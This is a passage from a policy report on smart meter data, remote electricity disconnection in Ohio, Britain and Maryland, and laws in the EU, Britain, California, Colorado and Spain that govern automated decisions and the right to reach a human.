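Separate consent has its own problems. The customer cannot see what the meter sends and has to trust the utility's settings. Many people will agree without much thought in exchange for an app or a discount. If the request covers "energy services" in general, they may be agreeing to analyses that do not exist yet. Separate consent also does not help a household that objects to the device itself, for instance because of its radio signal.

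Protection also depends heavily on the default. Alliant's customers have to ask for its reduced setting, whereas under a consent requirement, customers who do nothing share the least data.

The approaches differ in which part of the problem they address:

| Approach | Who sees the data | How detailed the data are | What anyone may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Naperville*, for publicly owned utilities | Utility staff; easier access for police could make the collection unlawful | 15-minute readings are allowed; shorter intervals might not be | No direct limit |
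| *Chatrie*, if courts extend it to meters | Police generally need a warrant | No limit | No limit on the utility |
| California's statute, as applied to SMUD | Police get no zip code lists without an ongoing investigation | No limit in the ruling | The utility may still analyze the readings |
| Consent to detailed data | The utility gets the details only if the customer agrees | Coarse unless the customer agrees | Little from coarse readings; otherwise whatever the consent covers |

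Limits on detail are the most dependable of these protections because they don't rely on anyone's good behavior later. If the utility has only a monthly total, neither a curious employee nor a better program can work out the family's bedtime from it. Customers who have agreed to share more still need rules about who may see their data, but an institution can break those rules for years before a customer notices, as happened in Sacramento.

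The American rulings contain few direct limits on inference. Such limits would matter most for AI, since a company may already hold the data it needs for a new analysis. For example, a rule might let a utility use interval data to calculate a bill but not to estimate how likely the customer is to lose their job. The utility would then have to ask again before using the same readings for something new.

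## What protects people when supply can be cut off from a distance?

Before utilities could cut off electricity remotely through smart meters, a worker had to go to the home to do it, which gave the household a last chance to pay, dispute the bill or explain that someone was ill.

American utilities cut off customers' power 13.4 million times in 2024, according to Skibell's *Utility power shutoffs exceed 13 million in 2024* (2026). The figure comes from the first nationwide survey by EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. An account that loses power twice can count twice, so fewer households than that lost power. The survey can't show whether smart meters increased cut-offs, because most American homes had them by then.

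### From a missed bill to a dark house

Ohio's disconnection rules date back to 1980 and are still based on someone coming to the door. But the state's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), has let some companies skip the visit at homes with smart meters. In March 2015 it approved remote cut-offs for 132,000 AEP Ohio customers, according to WOSU's *Court Rules AEP Can Shut Off Delinquent Accounts Remotely* (2015). It later expanded the area covered and gave Duke Energy a similar waiver.

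The table compares the Ohio Administrative Code's *Disconnection procedures for electric, gas, and natural gas utilities* with the procedure on a postcard AEP sent its customers. Bluffton Icon's *AEP Ohio mailer includes disconnect procedure announcement* (2025) reproduces the postcard.

| Stage | With a visit | Without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| After the missed bill | Written notice at least 14 days before the cut-off | Written notice in the monthly bill |
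| Ten days before | Another contact, from November 1 to April 15 | Another notification |
| Two days before | Nothing further | An automated call, a written notice or both |
| On the day | A worker tells an adult at the home, or leaves a notice there | Nothing at the home |
| Last chance to pay | The worker takes a payment, sends for someone who can, or offers another way to avoid the cut-off | The customer has to contact the company |
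| Cut-off | The worker disconnects the supply | The company sends a command to the meter |

AEP's customers get one more warning by phone or in writing, but the calls often don't reach a person. In AEP's pilot program, barely a quarter of the automated calls reached a live person, and about one in seven reached neither a person nor a machine, according to Kowalski in *Ohio advocates say there's still a need to knock on doors*. The rest, about 60%, reached a machine.

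A worker at the door can also find out what the company's records don't show. Peggy Lee, a legal aid lawyer, told Kowalski about a tenant who had never received the shutoff notice. An AEP worker who came to the home learned that the occupant was renting, and the tenant kept the power on. Lee said landlords commonly try to force tenants out by having their utilities shut off.

The utilities answer that visits expose their staff to threats and dangerous animals. A visit may also achieve little if the worker has no authority to help, and Ohio lets each company decide whether the workers it sends may arrange a longer payment plan.

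Visits also protect people in a way that isn't written into any rule, because they take time and money. Suppose a company has 500 overdue accounts and a crew that can visit 20 homes a day. The crew needs 25 working days to reach them all, and some customers will pay in the meantime. With remote switches, the company could cut off all 500 in a morning. Because a remote command costs almost nothing, the company might also cut off customers whose debts are too small to justify sending a crew.

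The same switch can restore power quickly once a customer pays. Maureen Willis heads the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents utility customers. She argued in WYSU's *More Ohio households lost power because of nonpayment in the last year* (2026) that companies should stop charging $40 or $50 for something they can do "with the flick of a switch".

### Do cut-offs rise when nobody has to visit?

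AEP's pilot area had 11% of the company's residential customers in 2016 but nearly 30% of its disconnections, so customers there lost power at about three and a half times the rate of AEP's other customers.

Consumer advocates used these figures to argue against remote cut-offs, but the comparison has no control group. The pilot area was in central Ohio, and AEP's later data show some of the state's highest disconnection rates in poor parts of Columbus, the region's main city. Some of the difference may have existed before remote cut-offs began.

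Before remote cut-offs, AEP made about a third of the disconnections by Ohio's reporting investor-owned utilities. From September 2020 to May 2021, it made nearly two thirds, though it served less than a third of the customers. Remote cut-offs may not explain all of the increase, because that period came just after a pandemic ban on disconnections and companies resumed at different speeds. FirstEnergy's disconnections rose from 29,000 to about 74,000 the following year, according to News From The States' *AEP cut 164,000 Ohioans' power for nonpayment last year*.

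AEP still stands out, with 15% of its customers cut off in the year to May 2026, against 3.6% at FirstEnergy, according to Kowalski in *More Ohioans are getting their power shut off as energy costs surge*. AEP did not explain the difference when asked. Duke is a better comparison because it has smart meters throughout its Ohio territory and a waiver from visits, yet its rate was at most half of AEP's. Remote switches evidently make frequent cut-offs possible but not inevitable, and a company's collection policy matters a great deal.

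Ohio's statewide totals are poor evidence of the meters' effect. Schladen reported in *Despite data center pressure, utility disconnections are down in Ohio* that electricity disconnections fell almost 12% to 272,817 in the year to mid-2025. They rose to 344,589 the next year. Debts and prices probably explain more of that swing than equipment does. The average debt at cut-off rose from $495 to $558.

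In Canada, BC Hydro disconnected about six times as many customers for not paying after it introduced smart meters (MacLeod, 2016, *BC Hydro Disconnections Spiked Significantly after Smart Meters Installed*). A company spokesperson said the meters had made remote cut-offs possible, while an opposition politician pointed to difficult economic times. Economic conditions alone seem unlikely to explain such a large increase.

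These figures suggest that removing the visit increases disconnections at some utilities, though they don't show by how much. PUCO wrote that an increase was "not surprising" given the efficiencies of smart metering. AEP's spokesperson replied that unpaid bills, not meters, cause disconnections. Both can be right, since a meter doesn't create debt but can change how a company responds to it. A regulator could measure the effect by ending visits in some neighborhoods a year earlier than in similar ones and comparing the two groups.

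### Protection for illness and cold weather

Ohio bars a utility from cutting off a home for nonpayment if a doctor, nurse practitioner or other listed professional certifies that doing so would be especially dangerous to a resident's health. The same protection covers people who need powered medical equipment. If the power is already off, the company must restore it if it receives a certificate within 21 days, and must do so the same day if the certificate arrives before 3:30 p.m. The customer also has to agree to a payment plan.

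Each certificate lasts 30 days, and a household can use at most three in any twelve months. Someone who needs an oxygen machine all year is therefore protected for at most 90 days a year. A company may also refuse a certificate if the customer has an unpaid balance from a bounced check and has received notice of this.

When AEP won approval for remote cut-offs in 2015, it said it would not use them on people who depend on medical equipment, have mental impairments or have shown difficulty understanding their bills, according to WCBE's *PUCO approves AEP disconnection plan*. The promise helps only customers whose circumstances AEP knows about, and a company that stops visiting homes has fewer chances to learn about those circumstances.

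Maryland and Virginia prohibit residential disconnections during extreme heat or cold, according to WTOP's *DC area power providers respond to groundbreaking report on electricity shutoffs* (2026). Ohio's weaker winter rule requires an extra ten days' notice and information about financial help, but it allows a utility to disconnect a household in January.

Ohio also issues an order each winter that lets any customer of a regulated utility keep or regain service by paying no more than $175, regardless of income. Customers have to call and ask for it, according to PUCO's *Help with the heat* (2025). A household with the average debt of $558 would still owe $383 after paying the $175. AEP has questioned the order's value for this reason, as the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Winter Protections Become Policy Flashpoint* reports, while advocacy groups want to make it permanent.

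Remote switching could make a weather-based ban on disconnections easier to enforce. A company's system could block every disconnection command while the temperature is below a set limit, and no crew would have to check the forecast.

### Does the Constitution require a hearing?

In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered what a publicly owned utility owes a customer who disputes a bill. Willie and Mary Craft had bought a former duplex in Memphis that had two sets of meters. The city's utility sent them two bills and cut off their service five times in about a year, while Mary Craft took time off work to try to sort out the mistake.

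The Fourteenth Amendment prohibits a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. The court ruled that the Crafts had a property interest in their service because Tennessee law let the utility end it only for cause. Before cutting off service, the utility therefore had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them make their case to an employee who could correct the bill. Its final notice to the Crafts had only told them to pay.

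The ruling does not require a formal hearing or a visit, so a public utility can disconnect people remotely and still comply. But the employee must have the authority to resolve the dispute. A chat agent that can only explain the balance would not satisfy the rule, nor would a call center worker who can only read it out. In 1978, the justices noted that utilities' reliance on computers added to the risk of mistaken cut-offs.

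Customers of private utilities can't invoke this ruling, because of *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, the 1974 decision that is also an obstacle to Fourth Amendment claims against such companies. Catherine Jackson sued Met-Ed, the utility in Judith Hendin's case, for cutting off her power without notice or a hearing. She lost, even though the company held a partial monopoly and the state regulator had approved its terms of service. The regulator had allowed the company to disconnect customers but hadn't ordered it to. Justice Marshall dissented, partly because the company was providing an essential public service with the state's close cooperation.

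A customer of AEP or Eversource therefore depends mainly on state rules. Ohio requires a company to review a decision to disconnect if the customer asks, and to send it to a supervisor on request. This resembles the *Memphis Light* procedure, but the rule requires only that the customer hear the result "as soon as possible", not that the power stay on until then. A regulator can also waive its own rules, as PUCO did with visits, without having to satisfy the Due Process Clause's test for public utilities.

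### How British suppliers moved people to prepayment

British energy suppliers can also use a smart meter to make a customer pay in advance. The customer buys credit, and the power goes off if the credit runs out. Ofgem calls this "self-disconnection", even when the supplier imposed the arrangement.

To fit an old-style prepayment meter against a customer's wishes, a supplier generally had to get a warrant and enter the home. Which?'s *Can your energy company force you to have a prepayment meter?* explains that a supplier can switch a smart meter to prepayment with a message over the national metering network. The supplier should give at least seven working days' notice but needs no warrant, so remote switching removed the need for a court's approval as well as a visit. That approval may have given customers little protection. End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *British Gas fined £20m over forced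 prepayment meter scandal* says that courts still approve warrants in batches and that customers can't defend themselves properly.

In the first half of 2022, suppliers switched the smart meters of 48,062 households to prepayment because of debt, according to figures published by the End Fuel Poverty Coalition. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023), which obtained the data from Ofgem, reported nearly 78,000 customers. That figure seems to combine electricity and gas, so it probably counts some homes twice.

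Suppliers also fitted more than 94,000 prepayment meters under warrant in all of 2022, according to City A.M.'s *Energy firms installed nearly 100,000 prepayment meters before Shapps crackdown*. If they switched as many smart meters to prepayment in the second half of the year as in the first, remote switching was about as common as the forced entry that caused the public scandal.

In early 2023, after press reports about how British Gas's contractors had treated customers, Ofgem asked all suppliers to stop both practices while it investigated.

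### What the investigations found

Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) covered more than 150,000 accounts and found 1,925 cases, or about 1.3%, in which a customer should not have had a prepayment meter. Ofgem attributed most of these cases to human error or poor checks. In one, a customer who had to buy credit with cash couldn't get to a shop because of mobility problems.

When some suppliers switched customers to prepayment without having managed to reach them first, they collected old debts through the meter at a high default rate. They agreed an affordable rate only if the customer got in touch. Customers who didn't might be unable to buy enough credit to keep their electricity on.

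A separate investigation of British Gas found a much higher error rate. According to Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026), outside auditors examined a random sample of 383 of the 202,617 cases in which the company had switched a meter remotely or pursued a warrant. In 40 of them (10.4%), the customer had a prepayment meter when it was not safe or practical. Ofgem thought this rate could reasonably apply to the whole group, or about 21,000 cases.

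British Gas may have behaved worse than its competitors. The method could also have affected the 1.3% figure, which came from a reassessment of customers that Ofgem required suppliers to carry out, not from an outside sample.

British Gas also made little use of smart meters' ability to show quickly that a home has run out of credit. It monitored customers with smart and traditional meters in the same way. In 2023 it began requiring some customers who needed more emergency credit to share their bank data. It normally turned down those who refused this digital check, although the check had nothing to do with their meters. Ofgem found that this practice broke its rules.

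The suppliers in the wider review paid £7 million to 46,027 customers. The standard payment for a wrongful installation or switch was £1,000. The suppliers also wrote off £13 million of debt, on top of £55 million in earlier support. According to Ofgem, British Gas agreed to pay £20 million into a redress fund, write off up to £70 million of debt and compensate affected customers.

### How Britain brought back the visit

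Since November 8, 2023, British rules have treated a remote switch for debt without the customer's explicit consent as a forced installation. The supplier doesn't need to enter the home to make the switch, but it must still send someone there. Ofgem's *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023) sets out the conditions:

1. The customer has owed at least £200 for that fuel for three months or more and is not on a repayment plan or moving to one.
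2. The supplier has tried repeatedly to make contact. Ofgem now describes the minimum as ten attempts.
3. Trained staff have visited the home to look for signs of vulnerability, with a body camera or audio recorder running.
4. The supplier has concluded that prepayment is safe and practical for this household.
5. The customer receives some credit at the start, or a period in which the supply can't run out.

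Suppliers must never force prepayment on some households, including those with a child under two, those where everyone is over 75 and has no other support, and those that need a continuous supply for health reasons. They also must not reward staff based on how many installations they carry out.

Suppliers objected that fewer forced switches would leave more unpaid debt for other customers to cover. Ofgem estimated the cost at £4 to £16 per household a year but judged that the benefits, mainly from warmer homes, were two to six times as large. Suppliers also wanted looser rules for smart meters because customers can buy credit from home. Ofgem refused because some people pay only in cash and the smart functions sometimes fail.

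Remote technology doesn't have to end personal contact. Ohio waived the visit once the company could operate the switch remotely, but British rules required one in case the household needed it.

### A prepaid plan in Baltimore

Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) has proposed a prepaid program called FlexPay. *BGE's prepaid FlexPay plan would waive disconnection protections* (Biagio and Kasper, 2026) reports that the program would waive protections against disconnection and that seven of the eight letters supporting it came from organizations with ties to BGE. Biagio and Kasper write for the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that promotes clean energy and often criticizes utilities.

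The point about waivers is credible because BGE has asked for exemptions from state regulations and commission orders before. It did so in an earlier request for a prepaid pilot, which is the subject of the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 88438*.

Ordinary disconnection rules fit prepayment poorly because they are written for customers who fall into debt and then get weeks of warning, whereas a prepaid account can run out in days. Suppose a family puts $40 on its account and normally uses $5 of electricity a day. The credit would normally last eight days, but it would last only four if air conditioning doubled the family's use during a heat wave, when losing power is most dangerous.

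There is a reasonable case for letting people choose a prepaid plan. *Optimal Energy Rationing for Prepaid Electricity Customers* (2023) points out that customers can make several small payments a month and avoid deposits and credit checks. They also don't build up a debt that takes months to repay. The same paper notes that low-income customers may join prepaid programs voluntarily or be forced into them, and a person who can't afford a deposit may feel they have no choice.

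A utility could offer these advantages while keeping some protections. British suppliers provide "friendly-hours" credit, which keeps a prepaid supply on overnight and at weekends. A Maryland plan could similarly let an account go below zero during extreme weather or while a medical certificate is in force. A study described in RMIT's *Banning energy disconnections shouldn't destabilise markets, study finds* recommends extending disconnection protections to people with prepayment meters.

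### Does software choose whom to disconnect?

There is little public evidence that utilities use AI to decide whom to cut off. Most of the errors Ofgem documented were human. Ohio's rule regulates notice, timing and medical protection, but not how a company chooses among customers who are behind on their bills.

A 2024 settlement requires AEP Ohio to give the Consumers' Counsel its disconnection figures by zip code. Willis told Kowalski that the areas with the largest overdue balances did not always have the most shutoffs. The ten zip codes with the highest disconnection rates were mostly in poor parts of Columbus and Canton, and customers there lost power over smaller average debts than rural customers did.

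AEP evidently doesn't simply start with the largest debts, but the figures don't show what it does instead. A predictive score, a fixed limit on how long a bill may go unpaid, or an earlier start to remote cut-offs in the cities could each produce this pattern.

How a company chooses whom to disconnect matters because the existing safeguards mostly catch billing mistakes. Suppose two neighbors each owe $558, and software predicts that one of them will pay quickly if the power goes off. The company disconnects that customer but not the other. The disconnected customer can ask for a review, but the bill is correct, and Ohio's rule doesn't require the company to reveal the prediction. The right to reach an employee who can correct a bill does little for a customer who objects to how the company chose them.

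## Which laws let a person refuse an automated decision or insist on a human?

A customer who objects to an automated decision may want to refuse it in advance, have a person review it afterward, or talk to a human. A law that protects one of these options often leaves out the others.

Few of these laws mention electricity or water. Legislators mostly had loans, jobs, insurance and public benefits in mind, so a utility customer's rights can depend on a phrase written for another industry.

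### Europe's rule against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the example of an online credit application that software rejects without human review.

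A company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the decision. But European data protection authorities expect that employee to have the authority and competence to change the result, so someone who approves whatever the software suggests doesn't count. Whether Article 22 applies also depends on the decision's effects. Cutting off a family's electricity almost certainly qualifies, while advising them through an app to run the dishwasher at night clearly doesn't.

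Article 22 makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In those cases, the person has a right to human review instead of a right to refuse. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them.

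Consent is a weak basis for automated decisions about an essential service. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a supplier that required it before providing electricity would struggle to show that customers had a free choice.

### When an outside score counts as the decision

Companies often buy a score from another company and then make the decision themselves, which could leave nobody responsible under Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving SCHUFA's score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

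The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

This ruling seems to cover an electricity supplier that refuses payment plans because of a credit bureau's score. It helps customers less if the supplier's staff regularly depart from the score, because they may not be relying on it heavily enough for the ruling to apply.

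The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company needs an exception before it lets software decide. This matters a great deal when customers can't see the software, because most of them would never know to object.

In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation had to be intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough.

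### Does "necessary" mean that no human could do it?

Utilities would probably rely on the contract exception, since every customer has a contract. On a strict reading, an automated decision isn't necessary for that contract if an employee could have made it, even if more slowly. An employee could make almost any decision about a household bill, so on this reading the exception would rarely apply.

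In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the test as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Companies could then use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Some businesses welcomed this as a clarification. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued in a February paper (EDRi, 2026) that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards, and objected in a March position paper (EDRi, 2026) that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

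For essential services, I think EDRi is right to worry. Under the strict reading, a supplier needs enough staff to decide the cases that seriously affect people, unless another exception applies. Under the proposal, the supplier could automate all of those decisions and keep a smaller team for customers who complain. Customers would still be entitled to human review, but only those who realized that software had made the decision would ask for it.

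The change may never become law. Member governments discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the GDPR changes were still before the Council and the European Parliament in July. The existing article applies unless both institutions agree to change it.

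### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, treats several uses in essential services as high-risk. They include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or health care, and software that scores people's creditworthiness. According to the act's preamble, credit scores can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone line, so a supplier's score for payment plans could qualify as high-risk. Software that detects financial fraud does not.

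AI is also high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure is one example.

The AI Act does not let a person refuse any of these systems. It mainly places duties on the organizations that build and use them, such as managing risks and assigning people to oversee the software. Someone adversely affected by a significant decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. But that right excludes safety components in energy and water, so residents can't use the act to find out why they lost their water if such a system misjudges the pressure.

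Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, unless legislators agreed on a delay, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*. In May, legislators reached a political agreement to delay them. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records that the EU adopted the amendments on June 29, effective July 27. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start date for high-risk uses such as credit scoring.

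The act also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious, but it does not give customers the right to talk to a person instead.

### Britain keeps the review and drops most of the ban

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a weaker rule. Companies may generally let software alone make significant decisions, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, have a human intervene, and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

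A British energy supplier can therefore automate decisions about payment plans without showing that this is necessary for the contract. The customer can't prevent this, but can insist that a person review the decision. If the software takes into account that someone in the home uses an oxygen machine, the stricter limits may apply.

A practical argument for the British approach is that fewer households have to wait for an employee. Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 requests for payment plans and its software approves 900 within seconds. A ban would make all 1,000 households wait, although most would be happy with the software's answer. With human review, employees look at no more than the 100 refusals. The disadvantage is that those 100 households have to ask for the review themselves, often while a bill is overdue and a cut-off date is approaching.

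### California lets the company choose

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give consumers a right to refuse some automated decisions, but companies can offer human review instead. Companies that already make such decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology must also make a "significant decision", one that provides or denies someone financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care.

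A company that offers the opt-out has to follow these steps:

1. It notifies people before it uses the technology. The notice must name the specific decision, explain how the software reaches it, and describe what happens to people who opt out.
2. It provides at least two ways to opt out. A company that deals with people online needs a form that they can reach through a link in the notice, and a cookie banner is not enough.
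3. If someone opts out in advance, the company must not start processing their information with that technology. If they opt out later, it has to stop within 15 business days and tell its contractors to do the same.
4. It gives people a way to confirm that the opt-out worked. It may not retaliate against them, and it generally has to wait a year before asking them to change their minds.

On paper, California's opt-out is better than what most smart meter customers get. The state's privacy law generally treats charging people more for using their rights as retaliation, so a company would have trouble charging a fee for refusing. The required confirmation also helps people find out whether their refusal took effect, a problem that Ofgem's AI guidance doesn't resolve.

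But a company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer has to understand the software's output and consider whatever the customer submits. The company chooses which right to offer, and most will surely choose appeals, because they then need staff only for people who are unhappy with the result.

California's rules on automated decisions do not cover a decision if an employee knows how to interpret the software's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency covered software that substantially helped a human decide. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed the definition to focus on higher-risk uses, which it described as those without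 any human involvement.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, opposed this. In EPIC's *CPPA Votes to Adopt Weak Cybersecurity, Risk Assessments, and ADMT Regulations*, litigation director John Davisson calls the new definition "dangerously underinclusive". EPIC's *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better* argues that the definition excludes companies whose employees rubber-stamp the software's decisions. The final wording doesn't support that reading, because it requires analysis and rubber-stamping involves none. But customers can't see how long an employee spent on their file, so a company could probably claim more human involvement than there was.

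In a late change that favors consumers, the agency removed a draft exception that would have let companies deny an opt-out from software they used for security, fraud prevention or safety. A company that wants to keep suspected fraudsters from opting out now has to offer them a human appeal.

### How utilities mostly fell out of California's rules

California's draft also counted decisions about "essential goods and services" as significant, which would arguably have included electricity and water. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted that phrase, along with insurance and criminal justice, saying it wanted to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". It said it might revisit the definition.

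As a result, a decision to disconnect someone's electricity doesn't appear to count as a "significant decision" in California, but a decision about how they may pay for it might. The final rules define financial or lending services to include "installment payment plans", which seems to cover a plan to pay off an overdue electricity bill. A utility could dispute this, because the agency may have been thinking of stores that let shoppers pay in installments.

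The rules do not cover publicly owned utilities, because the California Privacy Protection Agency does not treat government entities as businesses. PG&E's customers may therefore have rights that SMUD's customers in Sacramento do not, even if both utilities use the same software.

The agency also dropped a requirement to notify people after an adverse decision. The notice given before the system is used must still describe the appeal, but a customer could receive it long before they fall behind on a bill. If they are later refused, they have to remember that they can appeal or look for the instructions.

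### Colorado's new law and other American rules

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in 2024 and replaced it before its main requirements took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

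Colorado's replacement AI law entitles people to an explanation, a chance to correct the data, and meaningful human review after a decision has gone against them (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). It drops the requirement that companies carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, so it probably applies when an employee studies a risk score and then agrees with it, while California's rules may not. Colorado also requires an explanation after a refusal, which California no longer does, so people know they have something to contest.

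Neither state's law clearly covers utility service. Colorado's law covers areas including lending, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*. Xcel Energy is a private company, so a customer would have to argue that a payment plan is a kind of lending. The state attorney general has until January 1 to adopt detailed rules, which could settle the point.

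Some states' general privacy laws are more promising for utility customers. Virginia lets consumers opt out of profiling that a company uses for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Under the statute, these include decisions about "access to basic necessities, such as food and water". Electricity could also qualify, since food and water are only examples. The law exempts government bodies and nonprofits, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Vermont also passed a privacy law in 2026, which takes effect in 2028.

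For a short time, the US government told its own agencies to let people refuse some uses of AI. In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructed them to provide, where practicable, a convenient way to opt out in favor of a human when AI affected people's rights, for instance in decisions about federal benefits. Agencies didn't have to offer an opt-out from software used only to detect fraud, and they could waive the requirement if it would cause them undue hardship or make the service less fair.

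In April 2025, OMB replaced that memorandum with one that has no general opt-out. The new memorandum requires agencies, "when appropriate", to give people affected by certain AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal. Neither memorandum applied to private utilities, but both are relevant to people who depend on a federal benefit to pay their electricity bills.

### Spain's right to reach a person

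Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) gives customers an unusually detailed right to talk to a human. It covers every company that supplies or distributes water, gas or electricity in the country, whatever its size, and large companies in other industries. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt their customer service, according to KPMG (2026).

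Companies may use chatbots and automatic answering systems, but not as the only way for customers to reach them. Customers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any later point in the conversation. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves.

The law also requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person within an average of three minutes. A dissatisfied customer may then ask for a supervisor, who has to take over during the same call or, if that isn't possible within three minutes, call back the same working day. A company may not hang up on someone because they have waited too long.

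These details prohibit common ways of hiding the option to reach a human. The company must also prove that it complied and must generally pay for an annual audit of its published customer service figures. Consumer authorities can penalize violations.

Spain's rule on disconnections may be the most valuable part for utility customers. If a customer's complaint directly concerns the reason for a planned disconnection, the company can't disconnect them until it has given a reasoned answer. The protection continues if the customer takes the complaint to an out-of-court dispute service. There are exceptions for dangers to people or property, and for cases where industry-specific rules override it. Ohio's rule lets customers ask for a review but doesn't keep their power on in the meantime.

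The law doesn't stop the operator who answers from relying on AI. The operator must be trained but doesn't need the power to reverse a decision. Under *Memphis Light*, by contrast, American public utilities have to provide an employee with that power for billing disputes.

Banking customers elsewhere in the EU have a narrower right to human contact. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have required companies that use chatbots, automated advice or similar online tools to provide human intervention on request. The right applies before the customer signs a contract, and afterward only in justified cases. Someone deciding whether to take out a loan online can therefore insist on a person more easily than someone who already has the loan and can't repay it.

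American proposals have focused on call centers. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, as introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let a caller who reaches an AI system ask for a human based in the United States. A 2026 draft in Russia goes further and proposes a right to service without AI. That right could cover AI used behind the scenes as well as in conversations with customers, but a utility could hardly exempt one customer from software that forecasts demand on a shared grid.

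### A household that software refuses a payment plan

Suppose a household owes its electricity company 600 euros or dollars and asks to repay it in six equal monthly installments. Software predicts that the household will miss payments and rejects the request. This example leaves aside any rules utility regulators may have on payment plans.

In the EU, a household refused a payment plan for its electricity would start with Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers significant decisions made by software alone. The refusal would count as one if nobody at the company considered the request, or if an employee merely passed on the software's result. If the company relied on an outside credit bureau's prediction, the SCHUFA ruling could make the bureau responsible too. The household would also have to show that the refusal significantly affects it. It has a good argument, because it may lose its electricity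 without the plan.

The company would probably argue that the decision was necessary for its contract. That argument should fail on the strict reading of "necessary", because an employee could have checked the payment history and decided. The company would then have broken the prohibition by letting the software decide, even though the household had not objected. Under the Commission's proposal, the argument might succeed, but the household could still demand human review.

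In Spain, the household could also phone the company and ask to speak to a person. If the household filed a complaint about the refusal, it could argue that the company had to leave the power on until it answered, because the complaint directly concerned the reason for the planned cut-off.

California's automated decision rules apply from January 2027, but they give no rights to customers of publicly owned utilities. To use them, a customer of a private utility first has to establish that a plan for paying an overdue bill is an "installment payment plan". The utility can then avoid the rules by showing that a qualified employee made the decision.

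If the rules apply, the utility will have told its customers in advance whether they may opt out or appeal. A household that could opt out could have had an employee decide from the start, while one that can only appeal has to wait for the refusal and then ask a reviewer to reconsider. It might explain, for example, that it fell behind because someone lost a job and has since found another.

A response to an appeal may come too late to prevent a cut-off. California's privacy rules generally give a business 45 days to respond, so if a household appeals on March 3, the utility could answer as late as April 17. The rules don't require the utility to delay a disconnection planned for March 20, nor do they let the household appeal the disconnection itself.

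In both places, a human may look at the same facts and refuse again. The household can contest how the company decided, but none of these laws entitles it to a payment plan.

### How the laws compare

| Law | What a person can insist on | Does it cover utilities? | Main exceptions and limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Refusal; human review if the company relies on a contract or consent | Yes | Contract, legal authorization, explicit consent; decisions in which a human really takes part | Data protection authorities and courts |
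| EU: AI Act | An explanation of some decisions | Yes, for credit scores and safety systems, but safety systems carry no right to an explanation | Delayed start for high-risk uses; financial fraud detection | National authorities |
| Britain: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human review | Yes | Stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data | The data protection regulator |
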